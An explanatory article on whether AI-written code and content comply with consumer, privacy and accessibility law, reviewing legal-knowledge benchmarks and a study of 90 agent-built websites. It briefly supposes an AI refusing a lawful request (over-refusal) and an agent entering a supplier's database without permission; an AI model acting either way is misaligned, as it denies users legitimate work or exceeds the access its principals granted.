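# Do AI models follow the law in the code and content they produce?

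## What does it mean for AI-written code or content to respect the law?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can write websites, mobile apps, online shops, privacy notices and advertisements from a short description in ordinary language. When people publish the result, the same laws apply to it as to any other website or advertisement. Under consumer law it must not mislead buyers, under privacy law it must handle personal data properly, and in many places accessibility law requires that people with disabilities be able to use it. These laws differ between jurisdictions, which are territories or legal orders with their own law, such as Germany, the European Union or California. An *artifact* is anything a model produces that other people will use. It respects the law of a jurisdiction if its publisher can publish it there without breaking that law.

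### How a model learns to write code

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in developing one. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, through a network of adjustable numerical connections. The network predicts the next piece of text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and then rewards the outputs that human raters prefer or, for mathematics and code, the outputs that a program can verify as correct.

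Pre-training text includes a good deal of law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, mention court decisions, legislation, patents and treatises. (Legal alignment means trying to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods.) But the text also includes ordinary web pages, and Otter (2019), in *Externalities and Enterprise Software*, reported that most websites were inaccessible to many people with disabilities. A model therefore learns both from legal rules and from pages that don't follow them.

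A coding agent is a language model with tools that plans, writes, runs and tests software over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program around the model builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, permission rules, any standing instructions from the user, the location of the working folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the final message. The main product is the code on the user's machine, but the user may read only the final message.

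A business's legal duties depend on facts such as what it sells and where its customers live. Nothing in this loop automatically gives the model those facts, so it has to guess unless they appear in the request, the standing instructions or the files in the folder.

### Software that its publisher has not read

Many users never look at the code a model writes for them, a practice the programmer Andrej Karpathy named *vibe coding* in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, defines it as telling a model what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. The article distinguishes this from "agentic programming", in which programmers let a model write all the code but still review it.

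*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals reported always checking the code before using it. The only respondents who reported never checking were non-developers. All three groups rated AI-written code similarly, as useful but often flawed, but non-developers more often gave up on debugging because they could not understand the code. These are self-reports from an online panel, and the boundaries between the groups are imprecise. Of the respondents whom the researchers could match to a questionnaire from four weeks earlier, about a quarter had changed their description of their own experience. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 practitioner sources, similarly found that people skip testing, trust the output, or hand the checking back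 to the AI.

Much of this software matters only to its author. Nearly two-thirds of the non-developers in the survey used vibe coding for hobbies, and only 28% used it for work. But some of it is commercial. Lovable, which sells a chat-based app builder, reports in *A first look at the build economy* (2026) that 80% of its users work in non-technical roles, eight in ten intend to earn money from what they build, and their projects, including online shops, draw 720 million visits a month. The Next Web reported more than 50 million projects in June 2026. That averages about 14 visits per project per month, so the typical project has a tiny audience, and the legal exposure presumably falls on the minority of projects that are live shops and services.

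Reading the code would not settle whether it follows the law anyway. Years before coding agents came into use, Otter surveyed nearly 600 people and found that software developers knew little about the laws that apply to their work.

### A sign-up page that works

Suppose a grocer asks a coding agent to build a page where customers can subscribe to a weekly vegetable box. The finished page works as software. A visitor enters an email address and card number and receives a confirmation, the payment goes through, the order reaches the database, and the agent's own tests pass.

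A web form may show the word "Email" next to the box for the address without connecting the two in its code. A blind customer's screen reader, which reads pages aloud, may then announce only an empty text field. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the technical standard that many accessibility laws rely on, require a label that screen readers can find.

Further down, a box for marketing emails is already ticked. Where a firm relies on consent, EU data protection law requires an active choice, and leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged does not count as one.

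The page also offers no easy way to cancel, so a customer must find a telephone number and call during office hours. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) not to make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. German law requires a cancellation button on most websites where consumers can take out a subscription.

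Whether each of these defects is a breach depends on who publishes the page and where. The European Accessibility Act exempts the smallest service businesses. In the United States, federal law lets a firm send people commercial email until they opt out, so the same pre-ticked box may be lawful in Ohio and unlawful in Bavaria.

The grocer would notice some of the three defects more easily than others. The tick is in plain view, but the missing label is invisible to anyone who sees well and does not read the code. Trying out the page will probably not reveal the missing cancellation route, because a shopkeeper testing a sign-up page checks only that customers can sign up.

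### Precise rules and open standards

"Label every field" is a precise rule, while "do not mislead" is an open standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging what someone did. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a paper on copyright and language models, gives a speed limit of 55 miles per hour as an example of a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed as an example of a standard. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow because people have to predict what an adjudicator would decide. Kaplow argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

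The distinction largely determines what researchers can measure at scale in AI-written code and content. An automated checker such as axe-core, which tests a page for the violations a machine can detect, finds the unlabelled field at once. It cannot settle whether "Only 3 boxes left this week" is misleading, because that depends on how many boxes the grocer has and what an ordinary customer would take the words to mean. A person has to judge that, and two competent people may disagree.

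Code can follow a precise rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Labeling a field "Field 1" satisfies the wording of the rule but doesn't tell the blind customer what to enter. Lawmakers can also turn part of a standard into a rule. "Cancellation must be easy" is a standard, and the German requirement for a cancellation button is a rule with the same purpose.

### Knowing, spotting, producing and refusing

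One could ask a model to do four different things involving the grocer's page, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

*Legal knowledge* covers both stating a rule correctly and spotting a breach on request. For example, a user might ask a model whether EU law allows a pre-ticked box for marketing consent, and the model should answer no and explain why. A user might instead paste in the code of a finished page and ask what is wrong with it. The model then has to find the breach among hundreds of lines, and even a model that can state the consent rule may miss the one word that ticks the box.

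The grocer did neither of these things and asked for a sign-up page without mentioning the law, so whether the page was legal depended on what the model wrote. *Default compliance* is how often a model's artifacts meet the law when the request doesn't mention it. It can be low even when the model knows the law well. The *application gap* measures this difference as the share of cases in which a model breaks a rule in an artifact, counting only cases in which it states that rule correctly when asked.

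Refusing unlawful requests is a separate matter. If a trader asks for a page that hides the cancellation link so that customers give up, the request itself is the problem, and the model should decline or offer a lawful version. A model can also make the mistake of *over-refusal*, which is turning down a lawful request, such as one for a staff training quiz about obstructive cancellation pages, because it resembles an unlawful one. But being better at refusing would not have helped the grocer's customers, because the grocer asked for nothing unlawful.

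Kolt and colleagues observe that most existing evaluations measure legal capabilities, or how well a system performs legal tasks such as answering exam questions or interpreting contracts. Few measure whether a system complies with the law while doing something else, such as writing an advertisement.

An unlawful artifact is also different from an unlawful action by an agent. The grocer's page is a problem as long as it is online, whether a person or an AI wrote it. An agent acts when it does something in the world itself, such as emailing people who never agreed to hear from the business or refusing a refund to which a customer has a statutory right. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems are not currently legal actors with duties of their own, so strictly speaking the agent breaks no law by doing these things. "Unlawful" here means that the conduct would be unlawful if a human engaged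 in it.

An agent can act unlawfully and still produce a lawful artifact, or act lawfully and produce an unlawful one. For example, it might enter a supplier's database without permission to fetch prices and then build a page that complies with the law, or it might respect every permission but leave the box ticked. Both the action and the artifact can also break the law, as when an agent copies open-source code into an app and ignores the licence, a risk that the law firm Baker McKenzie described in April 2026. Evaluators can judge an artifact by inspecting the finished product, but they need a record of what the agent did to judge its actions.

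### Who answers for the page

The trader who sells through a page, or the publisher who put it online, is usually responsible for it. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority says a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if someone else designed or provided the agent. The same rules apply to information an agent produces for customers. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate the people affected.

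American sources take the same position. The US Federal Trade Commission (2025) wrote that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The law firm McDonald Hopkins writes in *Vibe coding, Real liability* that an organisation that collects personal data is responsible for protecting it, whether an employee, a contractor or an AI assistant wrote the application. None of this is a court ruling on a vibe-coded shop, but the principle is old. A shopkeeper is responsible for a false price on a sign even if someone else painted it. Depending on the contract, the grocer may have a claim against the company that supplied the coding tool, but the grocer is still responsible to customers.

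Regulators and lawyers tend to recommend human review. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to check regularly how an agent behaves and what it tells the public. Baker McKenzie suggests treating the agent as a junior developer and keeping experienced developers for quality control. Small businesses without a legal department, such as a grocer, mostly cannot follow this advice.

The grocer also can't be relied on to ask for the right thing. To write "leave the marketing box empty" in a request, the grocer would have to know that the tick is a problem, and could then have it removed anyway. Baker McKenzie describes how a coding agent completes the user's description with its own assumptions. Legal duties are among the things a lay user is most likely to leave out of that description, so default compliance matters a great deal for people without a lawyer. The grocer could easily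 add "make sure this is legal", but would have no way of telling whether the resulting page was legal.

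## How well do models know the relevant law?

When a model ticks the grocer's marketing box, we can't tell from the page alone whether the model knew the consent rule. Teaching it more law would help only if it didn't know the rule.

Researchers test models' legal knowledge in three ways. In a recall test, the model must identify a rule, such as which article of a statute covers the deletion of personal data. In an application test, it must judge whether the law allows a described situation, such as a clinic passing patient records to an insurer. In a code test, it must identify the legal provisions that part of a real program breaks. Code tests come closest to a coding agent's work because, for example, a line of code that switches on a phone's camera doesn't indicate that privacy law is relevant.

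### Recalling rules

Leading models knew US privacy law well by 2025. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models a 90-question sample exam for US privacy professionals, without letting them look anything up. GPT-5 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.0%, all above the 83.3% that the researchers treat as a definite pass for a human candidate. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 63.3%. The questions were multiple choice, which makes them easier than questions that require models to write their own answers.

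Models' knowledge of the law can differ by country. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared models' knowledge of two privacy statutes, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. Models answered 60 questions about each law, in both Arabic and English. Some questions asked which article governs a matter, and others proposed an article and asked whether it was the right one. Another 18 per law were traps with no correct article. One trap asked which article of the Saudi statute sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline appears only in the statute's implementing regulations. Models could always answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

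Alrajeh ran the test in July 2026 on three free-to-use models: Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Limits on free use cut the planned 720 responses to 372. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only 55 of its planned 240 responses, so its results are partial. In the table, a false citation is one to an article that is wrong, repealed or nonexistent.

| Model | Responses | GDPR: correct | GDPR: false citation | Saudi law: correct | Saudi law: false citation |
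|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 89% | 2% | 29% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 91% | 8% | 32% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (partial) | 55 | 93% | 0% | 46% | 42% |

The gap was widest when the models were asked which article governs a matter. They were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time on the Saudi law, where they cited a wrong article in 60% to 77% of their answers. Asking in English instead of Arabic made no consistent difference, so the weakness is in their knowledge of the Saudi statute, not their Arabic. Their stated confidence did not help identify the false citations, because it was at least 0.8 out of 1 for 91% of them.

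These numbers probably understate the models' knowledge of what Saudi law requires. To build a lawful sign-up page, a model needs to know when the law requires consent, not which article says so. Some of the errors also suggest partial knowledge. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The law has 43 articles, so random guesses would land that close only about one time in seven. The study is also limited because a single researcher compiled the answer key and it tested free models rather than the strongest available.

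Stronger models have trouble with citations too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented more than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which tests citation of court opinions from memory, explicit instructions to abstain made some models less likely to confidently invent a case but did not make citations more accurate.

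### Applying rules to described situations

A model can cite badly and still reach the right legal conclusion. The clearest recent evidence comes from *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which contains 6,149 questions on contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law in China, California and Germany. One situation, which any shop that sells subscriptions could face, is a 16-year-old buying a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval afterwards, under Californian law the teenager may be able to cancel it, and under German law it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

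When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 98.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. But their citations on the same questions scored 60.0, 60.6 and 46.1 out of 100, on a measure that penalises wrong or missing sources. All three models were released between February and July 2026.

The scores are near-perfect partly because of how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if three other language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on the answer and cited matching sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each remaining question. This process removes faulty questions, but also many that strong models find hard. The scores therefore show that these models know the settled, well-sourced rules, but are weaker evidence about whether they know disputed or obscure ones.

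A different format produced much lower scores. Yang and colleagues described one situation, listed several possible conclusions and had the model match each of three jurisdictions to the correct one. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 43.7% for GPT-5.6 and 40.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 and Gemini had answered almost every single-jurisdiction question correctly, so they evidently knew most of the rules. They also did worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 51.3%, so the format itself may have lowered their scores. The result still matters for anyone who sells in several countries, because a model that knows both German and Californian law may give the Californian answer for Germany. Working out which law applies is a separate problem.

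Some weaker models knew the law of one jurisdiction better than that of another, even on the simple format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model that anyone can download, scored 96.1% on Chinese law, 85.7% on Californian law and 72.7% on German law. The small Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% on Chinese law but 57.1% on German law. Both come from Chinese developers, whereas Llama 3.3 70B, from the American company Meta, scored about equally on all three.

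Older tests of the same kind gave lower scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 24,860 multiple-choice questions and 1,106 open questions based on legal materials from mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects that include consumer rights and data protection. Twenty models averaged 68.8% on the multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 80.5%, just ahead of GPT-4o. Ignorance of the law explains only part of the shortfall. Language models had converted much of the material into questions, and the researchers found only 89.8% of them correct when they checked samples by hand. Some models also lost marks by refusing to answer.

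Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, collected 6,351 cases in which information passes from one party to another, and had models decide whether a given law permits the transfer, prohibits it or does not apply. With a plain prompt, the best model reached 92.0% on the GDPR, 89.3% on HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and 78.2% on the EU AI Act. The GDPR figure is less impressive than it looks because, by the researchers' counts, 2,462 of the 3,137 GDPR cases were prohibited, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would have scored about 78%. A model could also often have told prohibited cases from permitted ones by their style, because the prohibited cases came from enforcement records and the permitted ones came largely from technology companies' privacy policies, which the researchers took to be lawful.

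PrivaCI-Bench also shows how much a score can depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues told models to plan their analysis and work through it step by step, GPT-4o-mini's GDPR accuracy fell from 92.0% to 65.7%, while QwQ-32B's rose from 80.5% to 90.1%. The models' knowledge of the GDPR did not change between the two prompts. Part of the change in scores may be due to formatting, since the researchers marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it.

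The evidence is mixed on whether giving models the text of the law helps them much, as it should if ignorance is their main problem. Li and colleagues found consistent gains when they supplied the provisions that applied, along with a breakdown of who was sending what to whom. When a simple search program selected the provisions, results often got worse: Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 85.3% to 76.6% on the GDPR, although it improved on HIPAA. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law in 17 areas, found that providing any legal text at all added only 0.8 to 2.4 points, so missing text was not the main obstacle on those questions.

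Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, gave every model they tested the relevant article of the EU AI Act, so the test did not depend on recall. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam proctoring, and steered about two-thirds of them towards breaking the Act. Three legal experts, from a team of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, then rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and ten models rated the excerpts on the same scale.

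The researchers measured each model's agreement with the median expert rating using a weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Scores ran from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rating was within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651, but this was measured with a different statistic, so we can't conclude that the models outperformed the experts. The "right" answer was itself uncertain because the experts sometimes disagreed, as when three of them rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5.

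When a model is used to check compliance, the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. The weakest model, o3 mini, gave a higher compliance rating than the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. As a checker, it would pass many documents that a lawyer would question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 tended to give slightly lower ratings than the median expert.

### Finding breaches in real code

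Models score much lower when they have to apply the law to software. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) labelled 1,951 GDPR violations in 15 open-source Android projects. The prompt briefly described each relevant article, so models had to work out which articles the code broke but did not need to remember the GDPR.

Given a single line or short passage of code, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, named a correct article on its first guess 61.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on its first guess 40.0% of the time, but its first five guesses included a correct article 77.6% of the time. For whole files, no model alone got more than 11.6% of its first guesses right, while an agent that could look up articles and search the code got 17.4%. The hardest task was to list every article that a snippet violated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 5.75% on a measure that accounts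 for both missed articles and false alarms. The measure gives every article equal weight, including two with only one example each.

The benchmark has serious weaknesses, so these results do not establish that models can hardly find privacy breaches in code. More than half of the violations come from one program, a tool for secretly controlling other people's phones, which is very different from the software an ordinary business such as a grocer's shop would use. All the examples are violations, so the test cannot measure how often models wrongly flag lawful code. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One marks a line that opens the camera as a violation of Article 32 of the GDPR, on security, because the code does not document the processing. The duty to keep records of processing is in Article 30, so a model that correctly disagreed with this label would lose marks.

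Whether opening a camera is lawful can also depend on a consent screen elsewhere in the app, which is not in the single line of code the model is given. Relabelling that line would not supply the missing context. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not account for such screens.

The same team extended the approach to three more countries in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025). Their benchmark, CompliBench, has 208 code snippets labelled under Brazilian privacy law, 239 under Singaporean law and 393 under Canadian law. Six models had to name the articles that each snippet broke. The prompts summarised each law and listed typical issues such as consent and retention. On a combined score where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.37 to 0.43 for Brazil, 0.34 to 0.38 for Singapore and 0.35 to 0.43 for Canada.

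Differences between the countries were small in the snippet task, presumably because the prompts supplied much of the law. In a second task, models had to rank the provisions involved in a file, a component or a line, and scores varied far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.33 for Brazil, 0.31 for Singapore and 0.40 for Canada, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.03, 0.04 and 0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done about as well as the others on the snippets, so its low scores seem to reflect trouble with the task more than ignorance of the three countries' laws. Scores for Canada may be higher because the Canadian labels list only nine provisions, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from.

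Both code benchmarks used models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current coding agents can find. But the results do point to a failure that exams don't test for, in which a model can be given a rule and still not recognize that a particular line of code triggers it.

### Where ignorance is a likely cause

Knowledge scores limit how many violations can be attributed to ignorance of the law. Suppose a model states a rule correctly 98% of the time, but 40% of the pages it builds break that rule. Even if every knowledge error led to an unlawful page, ignorance would account for only 2 of those 40 percentage points. Most of the rest would be due to the application gap. This calculation holds only if the knowledge test and the pages involve the same rule and the same model.

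Lack of legal knowledge can explain only a small share of the leading 2026 models' violations of the main EU and US privacy rules, or of the law on common consumer and contract questions in California, Germany and China. If one of these models pre-ticks the grocer's marketing box on a page for German customers, it very probably knows the rule against doing so. Small or free models are more likely not to know the rule, especially outside the jurisdictions they handle best.

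Ignorance is a much better explanation for noncompliance when a law is recent and little has been written about it online. Alrajeh suggests that training data explains the gap between the GDPR and the Saudi law. This is plausible, but the study did not examine the models' training data. The same may be true of other countries whose laws get little coverage online, but a comparison of two statutes cannot show how little coverage a law must have before the problem appears.

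Models are less reliable on the details of a law than on its principles. In six of nine responses to trap questions about deadlines that appear only in the Saudi implementing regulations, models wrongly attributed the deadline to an article of the statute. In two of four responses about a repealed Saudi article, they described its supposed content. These samples are tiny, but web pages often depend on this kind of detail. For example, a model could do well on general questions about German consumer law and still get the required wording of the cancellation button wrong.

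It is harder to judge how well models know accessibility law, because none of these tests focuses on it. If a model leaves the grocer's email field unlabelled, high scores on privacy and consumer questions do not show whether it knows the field needs a label.

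## Are the websites that models build accessible?

Researchers have checked many of the pages that models build for accessibility faults, but accessibility law does not apply to every page.

### Which websites the law covers

The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, publishes WCAG as a list of testable requirements called success criteria, each at level A, AA or AAA. WCAG is not itself a law, but laws that rely on it usually require level AA, which includes everything at level A. One AA criterion requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. The label missing from the grocer's email field is a level A requirement. Version 2.1 came out in 2018 and version 2.2 in 2023.

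The European Accessibility Act is an EU directive that applies to businesses through national laws, which have applied since June 2025. It covers a fixed list of consumer products and services, including online shops, banking, e-books and parts of passenger transport. Service businesses are exempt if they have fewer than ten staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The Act requires covered websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, the four principles of WCAG. For the details, businesses usually use the European standard EN 301 549, whose web requirements come from WCAG. *European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026) found court cases and warning letters but no published fines seventeen months after the national laws began to apply.

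The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has separate requirements for public bodies and businesses. Title II covers state and local governments, including public schools, courts, libraries and hospitals. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a rule that their websites and apps must usually meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Version 2.2 was already available, but WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, notes that it was not final when the Department published its draft rule in 2023. *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024), the Department's guide, gives the example of a county page about parks, which must comply even if a local design company built it. The same presumably applies to a page built by a coding agent. The rule's exceptions include archived pages, some old documents and posts by members of the public.

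Public bodies do not have to meet this standard yet, though their general duty to offer accessible services still applies. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for those with populations of 50,000 or more from April 2026 to 26 April 2027. Smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, still called this a tight timeline in November 2026. Part of the Department's case for the delay was that public bodies were generating a lot of potentially inaccessible content with AI, and that AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. The Department also plans to reconsider what the rule requires.

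Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers almost all types of businesses that serve the public, regardless of size, according to the Department of Justice's *Businesses That Are Open to the Public*. Title III sets no technical standard for websites. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* explains that many businesses still follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) because court orders and settlements with the Department have referred to them. Courts have also often turned to WCAG, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services*.

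Courts disagree about which websites Title III covers. Some require a connection to a physical place, while others include purely online businesses, according to *The DOJ's Withdrawal of 11 ADA Guidance Documents*, an article on a trade website. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, concluded from that month's cases that the outcome depends on where the plaintiff files. The disagreement matters to online sellers because retailers were the defendants in 47% of the 92 complaints reviewed for the *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), which lists 160 federal suits in one month.

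The ADA and the European Accessibility Act don't cover every website, though people often claim they do. Someone who publishes a travel diary for friends has no duty under either law. A grocer in Munich with four employees and a small turnover is exempt from the European Act, while a similar grocer with a shop in Ohio falls under Title III of the ADA. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to state in its introduction that both laws require accessibility for "any published website", with WCAG 2.2 as the reference. The American rule for public bodies specifies WCAG 2.1, and Title III specifies no version.

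### Ninety websites built by coding agents

Despite that mistake, Huq and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how accessible AI-built websites are when nobody asks for accessibility. They had coding agents build whole websites and then checked the sites in use, while most earlier studies had checked snippets of code or single pages.

The three projects were a catalogue for a course provider, a meal planner with recipes and a shopping list, and a travel journal with charts of the trip's costs. The researchers chose them partly by looking at 748 websites on the code-sharing platform GitHub that people had built with AI help. Each prompt was 225 to 680 words long and described the site's features but not how to code them. The agents also received the data to display, and built only the part of the site that runs in the visitor's browser.

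The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Huq and colleagues tested 22 combinations of agent, model and setting for how much the model reasons. They ran four of the combinations three times each and the rest once, which produced 30 versions of each of the three projects, or 90 websites.

To test a site, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a script that clicked and typed to carry out typical tasks, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the week's plan. The script saved the page at several points, and three automated checkers (axe-core, IBM Equal Access and QualWeb) examined each saved version. Checking these versions catches faults that checking only the home page would miss, such as an unlabelled field in a form that appears only after a click.

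All 90 sites had violations. On average, 80.43 elements per site, such as buttons, fields or pieces of text, broke at least one criterion. The best site had 2 such elements and the worst 425. Yet the sites worked: 80 of the 90 passed every functional test. The most common violations were these:

| Problem | Who is likely to notice | Sites affected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little contrast between text and background | People with low vision | 90 |
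| Controls without a usable name or role in the code | Screen-reader users | 58 |
| Structure visible on screen but missing from the code | Screen-reader users | 37 |
| Visible label differs from the name in the code | People who control a computer by voice | 36 |
| Page language not stated | Screen-reader users, who may hear the wrong pronunciation | 29 |
| Parts of the page that a keyboard cannot reach | People who cannot use a mouse | 22 |
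| Images or charts without a text alternative | Screen-reader users | 21 |

Low contrast was by far the most frequent fault, affecting an average of nearly 63 elements per site. Huq and colleagues suggest that one poor colour choice can spread through a whole site because the agent reuses it for dates, captions and secondary buttons. If so, the high count partly reflects one repeated mistake, and changing that colour could fix much of it.

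The grocer's unlabelled email field is typical. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, which had the most forms, some input fields or menus lacked reliable names or labels. One catalogue had a button that displayed the site's name, but its name in the code was "Go to course catalog", so a voice-control user who spoke the words on the button might get no response. The page language was missing in 29 of the 30 catalogues and in none of the other sites, so the cause is probably specific to the catalogue project.

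The researchers also gave each site a score out of 100. They averaged the percentage of elements with a violation and the percentage of checkable criteria that the site broke, then subtracted the result from 100. The mean score was 88.33, which makes the sites seem more accessible than they are, because a serious fault may barely lower the score. Suppose the grocer's page has 200 elements, the checkers cover 40 criteria, and the only fault is the unlabelled email field. The page would score 98.5, although a blind customer might be unable to sign up.

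Accessibility scores differed by model. In a balanced comparison of 36 sites, Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. Scores did not differ significantly between the three agents or between levels of reasoning effort. Chance also had a large effect. When the researchers repeated an identical setup three times, the best and worst scores were 6.6 points apart on average, not much less than the 8-point gap between the best and worst models. A single site may therefore score well above or below its model's average.

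The agents spent about half of their actions testing their work, but they did not check accessibility in any of the 90 runs. Of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, 39 mentioned accessibility, usually the names of controls, page structure or keyboard access. These topics include at least some of the requirements that the pages broke, so a lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the failures.

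These results show violations of WCAG, and whether those also break the law depends on who publishes the site and why. The same course catalogue could breach the European Act if a large company sold courses through it. If a big state college published it, it would come under the American rule for public bodies from April 2027. As a private exercise, it would raise no legal issue. The version of WCAG also matters. Thirteen sites had buttons that were too small or too close together under a criterion that exists only in WCAG 2.2, so those buttons would not put a college bound to version 2.1 in breach of its rule. The contrast and naming failures violate both versions.

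### What happens when the agent has accessibility instructions

The second part of the study tested Skills. A Skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent may load when a task matches its description. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 different accessibility Skills on GitHub. They picked two of the 50 most widely copied, a general accessibility audit and a contrast checker with three scripts that test colours. Most such Skills load only when the user asks for them. The researchers rewrote the two descriptions so that the agent would load the Skill without being asked after building the site, since a user who doesn't know about accessibility wouldn't ask.

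They then reran 24 of the original setups with each Skill, choosing eight per project, spread evenly from low to high scores.

| Average over 24 matched setups | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score (of 100) | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness (of 100) | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
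| Runs that included an accessibility check | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Text processed, in millions of tokens | 2.84 | 4.36 | 4.01 |

Both Skills helped, but every site still had violations. The general Skill raised the score in 19 of the 24 pairs and lowered it in 5. On average, it did not change the catalogues' scores, but it raised the meal planners' by 7.18 points and the travel journals' by 5.67. Surprisingly, the narrow Skill did not reduce contrast failures significantly more than the general one. Even with the general Skill, the agent did no accessibility check in more than half of the runs, so part of the improvement must come from the agent having read the guidance, or from chance.

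Some repairs created new faults. Agents using the general Skill gave controls more descriptive names in the code, but those names often left out the words shown on the screen. Such names may help screen-reader users but make the controls harder to use by voice.

The 19-point fall in functional correctness with the general Skill is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to install such a Skill by default. Judging by the averages, a few sites seem to have broken completely while most kept working. The meal planners averaged 62.5, which is what three completely broken sites and five perfect ones would produce, and the travel journals averaged 87.5, which fits one broken site in eight. Smaller faults spread over more sites could also give these averages. The difference matters because the grocer would notice a completely broken page at once, but might miss a single broken button.

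Broken sites might also inflate the accessibility scores, since a checker finds fewer faults on a page that shows little. This can't explain the whole gain, because the contrast Skill raised accessibility just as much while functional correctness fell by only about 3 points.

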